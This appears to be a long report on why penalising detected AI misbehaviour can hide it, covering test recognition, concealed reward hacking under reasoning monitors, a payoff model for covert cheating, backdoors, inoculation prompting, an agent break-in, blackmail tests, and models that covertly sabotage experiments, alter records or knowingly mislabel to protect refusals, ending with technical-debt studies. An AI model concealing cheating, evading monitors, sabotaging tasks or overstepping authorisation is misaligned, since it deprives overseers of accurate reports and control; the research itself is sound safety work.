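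Some evidence suggests that models often don't change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Another group found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI and Apollo's if all models work alike, but the results may differ because the models, tests and kinds of training did. A developer would therefore have to check each model.

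In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then steered its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Checking a model this way requires access to its internals, which outside testers often lack. One outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

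Training against failures that show up in tests can make the problem worse. Hochberg recounts an early example in which the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop organisms in a computer simulation from evolving faster replication. He tested each new organism separately and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When he disguised the test, they evolved to replicate faster only part of the time, so some always got through. He finally contained them by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

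Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to behave unsafely only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. They then penalised unsafe answers to prompts without the trigger. The model learned to recognise the trigger more reliably and still behaved unsafely when it appeared. This shows that a penalty can teach a model to be more selective about when it misbehaves without removing the behaviour. Because the researchers implanted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often training produces it by itself.

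### Penalising what a monitor catches

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and these thoughts often reveal cheating that the final answer does not. Developers may therefore be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model learning to solve coding tasks, using a second model to read the reasoning and flag cheating. According to Hochberg's summary, the model was more capable and better aligned after limited training than one trained without the penalty, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intention.

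Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

Google has since estimated what this kind of pressure does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any product, in which training had acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the course of that run:

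- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking, or obtaining reward without doing the intended task, became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run.

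The pressure also seems to have done little to reduce the hacking itself. Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start, and the number grew in line with the suspicious features, to 126. About 11 of the first 100 would have been silent, compared with 46 of the 126, so the hacks the model did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This is a rough estimate, since a suspicious feature is not always a hack. But a developer who watched only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% drop and thought the training had gone very well.

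A model can also learn to hide cheating even when there is no monitor to avoid. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a common penalty, unrelated to cheating, that keeps a model close to its earlier version during training. Models trained with it learned to hack while writing in their reasoning that they were really solving the problem. One possible reason is that honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the earlier version would have written. Silence about cheating is therefore a poor sign that a penalty for cheating has worked, and it doesn't prove that the penalty caused the silence.

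According to Hochberg, when OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag a sample, OpenAI keeps it in training and leaves its reward unchanged, because a penalty might train the model to hide misbehaviour from them. Training may therefore go on rewarding some behaviour that OpenAI already knows is bad, but the monitors will still detect it.

### When concealment pays

Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* presents a simple mathematical model of when penalties stop cheating and when they only hide it. An AI agent receives a series of tasks, some of which have no legitimate solution. On each task it works honestly, cheats openly, cheats in a concealed way, or reports that the task cannot be solved. Cheating counts as concealed if a monitor catches it less often than open cheating, whether or not the agent intends to hide it.

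A completed task earns a reward of 1. The other quantities are:

- *w*, the agent's belief, as a probability, that the task is unsolvable
- *e*, the cost of honest effort on a solvable task
- *k*, the cost of cheating, and *c*, the extra cost of concealing it
- *D* and *d*, the probabilities that the monitor detects open and concealed cheating
- *r*, a reward for reporting that a task is unsolvable, and *σ*, the share of such reports that the developer checks

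The expected payoff of each action depends on what the developer does about cheating.

| Action | No patch | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty plus reward for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Open cheating | 1 − *k* | 1 − *D* − *k* | −*k* | 1 − *D* − *k* |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − *c* − *k* | 1 − *d* − *c* − *k* | −*c* − *k* | 1 − *d* − *c* − *k* |
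| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | *r*[1 − *σ*(1 − *w*)] |

As a penalty, the agent loses its reward whenever the monitor catches it. Training makes an action more common as long as its reward is above the average for all four actions, so the action with the highest reward eventually becomes the most common.

To see how this works, suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. Cheating costs 0.05, concealing it costs another 0.05, and honest effort costs 0.3. (These numbers are only an illustration, and Hochberg's own example uses others.)

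| Action | No patch | Penalty | No reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, task certainly solvable | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Honest work, even odds | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Honest work, task certainly unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Without a patch, open cheating gets the highest reward on every task. The penalty reduces that reward to almost nothing, but concealed cheating still gets 0.60. Three conditions determine whether concealed cheating becomes the dominant behaviour.

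Concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if the detection it avoids is worth more than it costs:

*D* − *d* > *c*

In the example, 0.6 is far more than 0.05.

On a task that the agent knows to be unsolvable, the penalty stops cheating altogether only if concealed cheating pays less than nothing. When the first condition holds, this requires

*d* > 1 − *c* − *k*

The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating, and it catches only 30%.

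On other tasks, concealed cheating competes with honest work, and it wins if

*w* > 1 − (1 − *d* − *c* − *k*) / (1 − *e*)

With these numbers, the threshold is 1 − 0.60/0.70, or about 0.14. If an agent thinks a task has more than a 14% chance of being unsolvable, it does better by concealed cheating. Below that, honest work is the better choice, so the penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve.

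An agent that can't tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones would treat them all alike. If 30% of its tasks were unsolvable, it would end up cheating on every task, including those it could have solved, but if only 10% were, it would work honestly. Removing unsolvable tasks from training can therefore prevent cheating as well as save time.

Impossible tasks are common enough to matter. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July 2026 test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Hochberg says the incident doesn't show that earlier penalties had taught the agents to conceal anything.

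### Why the patch looks successful

The monitor's figures can be misleading in this situation. Suppose the agent cheats openly on 100 tasks before the penalty and covertly on the same 100 afterwards. The monitor would flag 90 cases at first and 30 later. Detected cheating would have fallen by two-thirds even though the agent cheats as much as before.

The switch may also come late. Suppose open cheating is *R* times as common as concealed cheating when the penalty begins. On unsolvable tasks, concealed cheating then overtakes it after a time of

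ln *R* / [*sq*(*D* − *d* − *c*)]

where *s* is the speed of learning and *q* is the share of unsolvable tasks. Going from *R* = 100 to *R* = 10,000 only doubles the delay, because the logarithm grows so slowly. In simulations with a neural network, rare concealment took longer to spread than this formula predicts, and sometimes did not take over before the run ended. So a developer could honestly report that a penalty worked, and be right for as long as anyone was checking.

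An obvious response is to make the penalty heavier by also deducting reward whenever the monitor flags the agent. With a large enough deduction, concealed cheating is no longer worthwhile. In the example, the deduction would have to be more than twice the reward for completing a task, or 2.4 times if the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest work. But the deduction makes concealment even more attractive relative to open cheating. If the monitor flags honest work as often as it flags concealed cheating, no deduction can stop concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks. The developer also can't work out the right deduction from the monitor's flags alone, because they don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

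### Removing the reward, or paying for honesty

A developer can also remove the reward for cheating instead of adding a penalty. For a coding agent, this might mean preventing it from changing the tests and scoring its solutions on further tests that it never sees. If this closes every loophole, concealed cheating earns a reward of −0.10 in the example and open cheating −0.05. Honest work never earns less than zero, so there is no reason to conceal anything. Cheating may fade slowly, though, because a wasted attempt reduces the reward only slightly.

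Finding every loophole is difficult. Developers tend to repair the ones their monitors detect, so those that remain may be the hardest to see. Removing the reward for exploiting loopholes could then favour concealment too.

The other option is to keep the penalty but also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable. OpenAI announced a similar approach after the July incident. Its expanded graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

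The developer has to check some reports, or the agent could collect the reward by calling every difficult task impossible. But checking too many is also a problem. Suppose a correct report earns 0.8 in the running example.

| Reports checked | What pays best |
|---|---|
| 10% | Reporting every task as unsolvable, even those that are certainly solvable |
| 29% | Honest work up to *w* = 0.14, then reporting |
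| 50% | Honest work up to *w* = 0.14, concealed cheating from there to *w* = 0.5, then reporting |

More checking can lead to more cheating because an agent that isn't sure may report a task as solved in good faith and turn out to be wrong. If a check finds the error, the agent loses the reward. Frequent checks therefore make honest reporting risky on the tasks where the agent is uncertain, and concealed cheating becomes the better option. The right level of checking depends on how much reward concealed cheating brings, which the developer usually doesn't know. Even at a checking rate of 29%, the agent gives up on some tasks that it could have solved.

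The timing of the reward for reports also matters. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network, the agent was still cheating covertly in 50 of 100 runs when the reward was introduced at the same time as the penalty. When the reward was in place from the start, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. A likely explanation is that most tasks in the simulation were solvable, so training on them discouraged reports in general. By the time reports on the unsolvable tasks would have been rewarded, the agent rarely made any.

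### How far to trust the model

Hochberg did not fit the payoffs to real training. Nobody has measured how much concealment lowers a language model's payoff, and no experiment has tested whether cheating begins above a certain level of doubt. Hochberg's model also keeps the detection probabilities fixed, whereas a real developer may improve the monitor and a real agent may find new ways around it. The threshold of 0.14 is therefore not a prediction about any actual system. The comparison behind it is more useful, because it shows that removing the reward changes the payoff of all cheating, while a penalty changes the payoff only of the cheating that the monitor catches.

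Hochberg also collected nine experiments in which researchers trained or selected a system against detected misbehaviour. All nine produced some hidden or displaced misbehaviour, which supports the model. In one, models penalised for using certain words in their reasoning switched to other words and kept using the same method. In another, a lie detector flagged dishonest answers during training. When the detector was inaccurate, the models learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of their answers.

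However, six of the nine compared different conditions, and all six found at least one in which the penalty did better. A more accurate lie detector, or a stronger pull towards the original model, produced honest answers. A model had learned to get bad code past a monitor that read only its code, or past one that also read its reasoning. When it faced both monitors, it could no longer use its reasoning to evade detection. Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs similarly found that the largest gaps between visible and hidden test results were less frequent under heavier penalties.

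Penalties seem to work best on cheating that is easy to detect. In Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking, for example, penalising the hacks prevented both the hacking and the wider misbehaviour that otherwise followed.

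## Fixes that remove the cause

A few research teams have tried both a patch and a deeper fix on the same fault. The best-documented case began in 2025, when researchers found that models from several AI companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, would sometimes resort to blackmail in a fictional test. The model handled a company's email, learned that an employee was about to shut it down, and found messages showing that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and compared several ways of removing it.

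### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic considered whether its safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from other training, and whether the safety training had a gap. The evidence pointed mostly to a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so the model had learned little about how to act as an agent in a dilemma. It seems to have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. When the researchers gave the AI in one test a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more often, presumably because the new name weakened the link to the character that safety training had taught.

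The researchers first tried the obvious fix. They generated scenarios similar to the test, kept about 10,000 in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new answers by giving the model an extra instruction, for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted this instruction before training. Both sets of answers showed good behaviour, but the new ones more often explained the ethical reasons for it. With the best instruction, misconduct fell to about 3%.

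| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma and the model only has to recommend what to do. This data is much less like the test, yet it worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size.

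In the final step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject of the conversations doesn't explain the improvement by itself.

Training on the advice data also worked better when the setting changed. The model trained on it had the best overall score in a broader automated assessment, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct in that assessment. Among Anthropic's products, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training. These two models differ in other ways, but the controlled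 experiments showed a similar pattern.

The test-like scenarios were a risky patch because they made the blackmail test much less useful for detecting the wider problem. The advice data is closer to a root-cause fix, although it works by adding something that was missing from training rather than removing something harmful.

### How firmly the lesson holds

The approach also works on other companies' models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on documents that explain the principles behind the examples used later in fine-tuning.

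In the first experiment, two copies of a small Llama model trained on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had previously trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the statements were the same, the documents must have determined how each copy generalised from them.

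Li and colleagues then used the method against blackmail-style misconduct. It reduced the rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, however, the examples alone did about as well on Qwen3-32B.

A small amount of contrary fine-tuning data can undo what a model learned from earlier training documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models that chose which ship to send on a trading run. The training documents described a charter of rules that sometimes required a more expensive ship. In every fine-tuning example, the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples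 (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced that rate to 13%.

The second model could still recite the charter and still said that it preferred rules to profit, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples also had a weaker effect. The larger model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the documents. This is a real improvement, but 53% is too low to rely on for important rules.

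These ships and charters are artificial, and Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning and even grew. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Developers probably can't rely on having taught a model good reasons if later training rewards something else.

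### One line about cheating

A root-cause fix can take as little effort as a patch. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then let it learn to cheat in environments the company had used to train Claude. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests. According to Hochberg, it pretended to be aligned, and when the researchers asked it to write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials.

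After ordinary safety training, this misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled a chat. But *Conditional misalignment* reports that up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, and its effect did not extend far beyond them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, in this case by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

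The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with bad character, so when later training rewards cheating, the model becomes more like a character who cheats. The instruction gives the model an innocent explanation for the cheating instead.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose 5% of the characters a model can imitate are malicious, and that malicious characters cheat 90% of the time. The others cheat 5% of the time if nobody has allowed it. The probability that a character who cheats is malicious is then

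0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

If cheating is allowed, the others might also do it 90% of the time, and the probability becomes

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.05

Cheating is then not evidence of malice. These numbers are invented, and training does not literally carry out this calculation, but the calculation explains why one sentence can change what a model learns from the same behaviour.

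*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and compared more options. Its 103 coding problems had incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

| What the researchers changed | Did the model learn to cheat? | Wider misalignment after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Clearly higher |
| Closed the known loopholes | No | Low |
| Added an inoculation line during training | Yes | Low |
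| Trained the model beforehand on documents approving of reward hacking | Yes, and faster | Highest |

The last row shows that a fix can appear to remove the cause without doing so. After training on about 56,000 such documents, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break.

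Inoculation also has limits. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. The misbehaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that explained them. When later tests used the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the wrong answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Written reasoning in the training data helped too. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding it was part of a change that reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's models had trained on their own answers and reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked so well for them.

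Inoculation is a root-cause fix for the wider misalignment but not for the cheating itself, because it leaves the reward for cheating in place. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed the training instruction, so the cheating doesn't always continue after training. Closing the loopholes is still the better fix when a developer can find them all, but developers usually can't, which is the main reason inoculation is useful.

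### Repairing impossible tasks

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a task and its reward can together produce misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents were looking for solutions and scoring details for a set of hacking exercises, many of which no OpenAI model had solved.

OpenAI called this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including tasks that seemed impossible, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages between agents. Hochberg replies that none of these is unusual. Tests often contain broken tasks, and developers build agents to persist. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work with other agents, and that training reinforced the ways of communicating that agents improvised during it.

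A reward that counts only finished tasks could teach an agent to persist too long. Suppose an agent has worked for hours and has a 1% chance of finishing its task. If finishing scores 1 and stopping scores 0, carrying on scores 0.01 on average. Training therefore favours carrying on, and it rewards the agent more for finding any trick that raises its chance of success. If correctly reporting that the task is broken scored 0.5, the agent would do better to stop and report it.

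OpenAI's new graders change this calculation by rewarding such reports. They are therefore an attempt at a root-cause fix, unlike the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI introduced at the same time. Only penalizing break-ins might have taught the agents to hide them, as in Hochberg's comparison of penalties with removing the reward.

Removing impossible tasks helps in training, but it is harder to do in tests of a model's capabilities. A task that no model has solved may be broken, or it may be the one that shows when a new model has become dangerous.

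OpenAI built a test based on the incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. In the first results, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new graders, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways. Astra may also have detected that it was being tested. According to the AI news site Transformer, Astra's reasoning mentioned this possibility much more often than Sol's, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research considered its own tests of limited use as a result. A test modelled on one incident is also narrow, like the blackmail test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed. OpenAI's wider tests support the claim that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, but they also showed that, when told to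 try, Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

### Changing the pretraining data

If the fault is dangerous knowledge, a developer can filter the relevant documents out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) showed that rigorous filtering can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical topics. However, the filter has to be ready before pretraining starts, and a developer who forgets a topic must repeat this stage, the longest in training, to correct the mistake.

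Filtering is less suitable for preventing bad behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models misbehave partly because they learned from so much writing about misbehaving AIs. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training material about AI. They gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the bad one.

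| Pretraining data | Bad choices, topics in the added documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing the bad ones did. In many of the added documents, an AI considers a harmful action, rejects it and explains why. A model can't learn how to handle such a situation if its training data never includes one, which matches Anthropic's diagnosis of the blackmail.

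The difference lasted through ordinary fine-tuning. When instructed through a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%.

The drawbacks were fairly modest. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on one H100, a specialised AI chip. The figures for Olmo 3 imply a price of roughly $2 an hour, so a run would cost about $40,000, but a leading company's model would cost vastly more. A developer may not have to retrain a model from scratch, though. Adding the good examples in an extra stage of a billion tokens, after 550 billion tokens of ordinary training, gave a bad-choice rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, close to the 13.2% from including them throughout.

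However, these small models answered multiple-choice questions, and the effect may not carry over to more realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

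On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In chat tests, copies given good documents and copies given bad ones usually had similar results, and both did at least as well as copies given none. In tests of the models as agents, there was no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggested that exposure to text about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents behaved well.

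OpenAI deliberately left safety training out of this experiment, so nothing later in training reinforced the good examples. That may be why its result differs from Anthropic's. Changing the pretraining data looks like a promising first step, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect it to work alone. Tice and colleagues also found that their documents did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful examples.

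### The case for studying training

All these fixes require some knowledge of how training produced the fault. Biderman and colleagues argue in their *Position* paper that AI researchers put too little effort into gaining that knowledge. The paper's title comes from the film-making phrase "fix it in post", which means leaving a problem on set for the editors to correct later.

Biderman and colleagues want a science of training that advances in stages. Developers would first be able to predict a model's properties before training finishes, then to notice and correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually to design training that produces the properties they want.

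Researchers can already predict some results of training. Developers can use a model's size and computing budget to forecast quite accurately how well it will predict text. Researchers also guessed that models memorise material better if it comes late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later experiments with better methods did.

Designing training data to produce a desired result is much further away. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they really work in it. The training pictures clearly influence the generator's bias, but giving them real-world proportions isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves the goal.

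Anthropic's work on blackmail supports their argument, since looking for the cause led to a fix that also worked in new situations. It also suggests that developers don't need a full theory to find such a fix. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, but they compared a few explanations, tried many datasets, and checked the results on tests unlike the training data.

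The most serious objection is that users need protection before researchers understand training well enough to fix the causes of failures. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick measures are often necessary. But they also blame many recurring failures, including jailbreaks, directly on the habit of fixing models after training, which goes further than their evidence. Developers would probably still need filters against requests for help with weapons, however well they understood training.

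A developer may also look for the cause and not find it. Suppose a model quietly does worse work on one kind of task, and its developer can establish only that the problem grew during reinforcement learning. The developer would then know which stage of training to investigate, but still couldn't remove the cause. Penalising the poor work that a monitor catches might only teach the model to hide it better.

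Even a successful search for the cause takes time. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in Claude 4, but released two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with only the narrow training on test-like scenarios before the broader fix arrived in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, the goblin repair could only help models that OpenAI had yet to train. Stopping to wait can also be expensive, as OpenAI's training pauses showed.

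### After the blackmail stopped

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues then looked for other failures in that model, its successors and models from other companies (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). They ran fictional scenarios with an automated auditor and read the results themselves.

In one scenario, an AI company asks the model to run an experiment that it has already objected to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions. The Claude models often blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team afterwards rather than hiding it. Opus 4.5 did so in 8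 of 20 runs.

In another scenario, a company founder asks for help keeping investors from finding out about a suspicious payment to himself. Several other companies' models changed the records in most runs. The Claude models were more careful, though not perfect.

The Claude models did worse in the third scenario. Lynch and colleagues asked them to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. That model had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But the researchers also told the Claude models that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse in the same way. Many of the Claude models knowingly gave the wrong label.

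| Model | Openly interfered with the experiment | Altered the founder's records | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% |

When the researchers reversed the consequences so that the correct label would protect the refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The model could clearly identify the correct label, but had given the wrong one because of the effect the label would have.

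These percentages are a poor guide to how often such things happen in real use. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and chose refusals on subjects to which Claude models tend to give weight, which makes comparisons with other companies' models unfair. Still, every model in the table came after Anthropic adopted its broader training, so this training had not removed the models' general willingness to act on their own judgement against instructions. It might even have encouraged the mislabelling, since a model that has learned to give weight to ethical reasons may protect other models that act on them. That is speculation, but developers should check for this kind of side effect after any fix that changes a model's values.

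The researchers reduced the mislabelling with a patch. They added a stricter definition to the prompt, stating that a refusal counts as non-compliant even when the reasons for it are ethical. Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label 92% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 7% of cases, down from 86%, but in most of the rest it gave no usable label, usually because it refused to choose. A developer who needs reliable labels quickly should use the stricter definition, but it doesn't change the model's motive, so the mislabelling may return when a prompt is less carefully worded.

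## What software studies show about deferred fixes

Software developers have taken shortcuts for decades, and researchers have measured some of the consequences. Their results help show whether safety debt, the work needed to close the gaps in a system's safety measures, is likely to grow as the debt metaphor suggests. But in most software studies, "interest" means the extra work a shortcut causes while it stays in the code, whereas interest on safety debt means the increase in the work needed to repair it. A shortcut could waste an hour every week and still be no harder to repair after a year.

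### Time lost to technical debt

*Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019) describes a ten-month study in which 43 developers reported twice a week, for seven weeks, how much working time they had lost to technical debt. They lost an average of 23.1%, or more than one day in a five-day week. Losses were highest when they had to do additional testing.

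Losses varied widely around the average. The median was 17.1%, but six developers lost more than half their time. The developers themselves decided what counted as a loss, and some of the work might have been necessary even in a well-designed program. In an earlier survey, 258 practitioners who gave a single overall estimate put the loss at 36%, so the result depends partly on who is asked and how. Still, Besker and colleagues repeated the study with 47 developers at a German company and reported that the results confirmed their earlier findings.

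Managers knew much less about the lost time than developers did. One manager called a loss of around 25% "unacceptable", while a developer considered the same figure quite reasonable for maintaining old code.

In *Code Red* (2022), Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg used a tool to rate the code quality of 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases. The low-quality files had 15 times as many defects as the high-quality ones, and resolving an issue in them took 124% more time on average. The longest resolution times were nine times as long as those in high-quality files. The comparison can't show how much of these differences poor quality caused, because the hardest parts of a program may be both messy and full of defects due to their difficulty. Tornhill also founded the company that sells the tool.

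### Shortcuts that seem to do little harm

Other studies found much weaker links between shortcuts and defects. Some of them examine *self-admitted technical debt*, which means shortcuts that developers acknowledge in code comments, often marked "TODO" or "FIXME". *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (Maipradit, Lin and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study by Wehaibi and colleagues, which found that files with such comments did not have more defects than files without them, but that changes involving the shortcuts were more complex.

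Automated warnings also predict defects poorly. Lenarduzzi and colleagues examined SonarQube, a widely used tool that checks code against a list of rules and estimates how long each violation would take to repair. They matched its warnings with about 4,500 defects across 39,500 code changes in 21 open-source systems. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (Molnar and Motogna, 2020) reports that only 26 of the more than 200 rules were related to the introduction of defects.

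These results may be compatible with Tornhill and Borg's, because each study counted something different as debt. A developer who writes "TODO" knows where the weak spot is and may take more care around it. Many SonarQube rules concern how easy code is to read, which affects the next programmer more than the user. The two results suggest that the number of shortcuts is a poor measure of danger. Counting the patches on an AI model could mislead in the same way, since a goblin instruction and a filter against weapons requests would each count as one.

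### Does the repair become more expensive?

Guo and colleagues followed one maintenance task that a real software project had put off. Maipradit and colleagues report that the delay tripled the cost of the work. This is the clearest example of interest, as the term is used for safety debt, but it is only one task. A different task might have cost the same later or become unnecessary.

Existing debt can also lead to new debt. In 24% of their reports, the developers in Besker and colleagues' study said an old shortcut had forced them to take another. More than half of these cases were only "to a very little extent", and just 3% of all reports described the effect as great. Most of the developers interviewed blamed time pressure. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Ramač, Mandić and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 653 practitioners in six countries, found that deadlines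 were the most frequently named cause of debt and that late delivery was among the most frequently named effects. Debt can therefore help create the time pressure that produces more of it, much like firefighting in organisations.

If technical debt usually compounded, old programs would have a lot of it. Molnar and Motogna ran SonarQube on all 110 released versions of three open-source Java programs, covering more than ten years of development for each. The last column below shows their debt estimates divided by program size.

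| Program | Lines of code, first to last version | Estimated repair work | Repair work per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeMind | 2,770 to 43,269 | 5 to 86 days | 1.8 to 2.0 days |
| jEdit | 22,311 to 96,195 | 43 to 211 days | 1.9 to 2.2 days |
| TuxGuitar | 8,960 to 105,113 | 11 to 77 days | 1.2 to 0.7 days |

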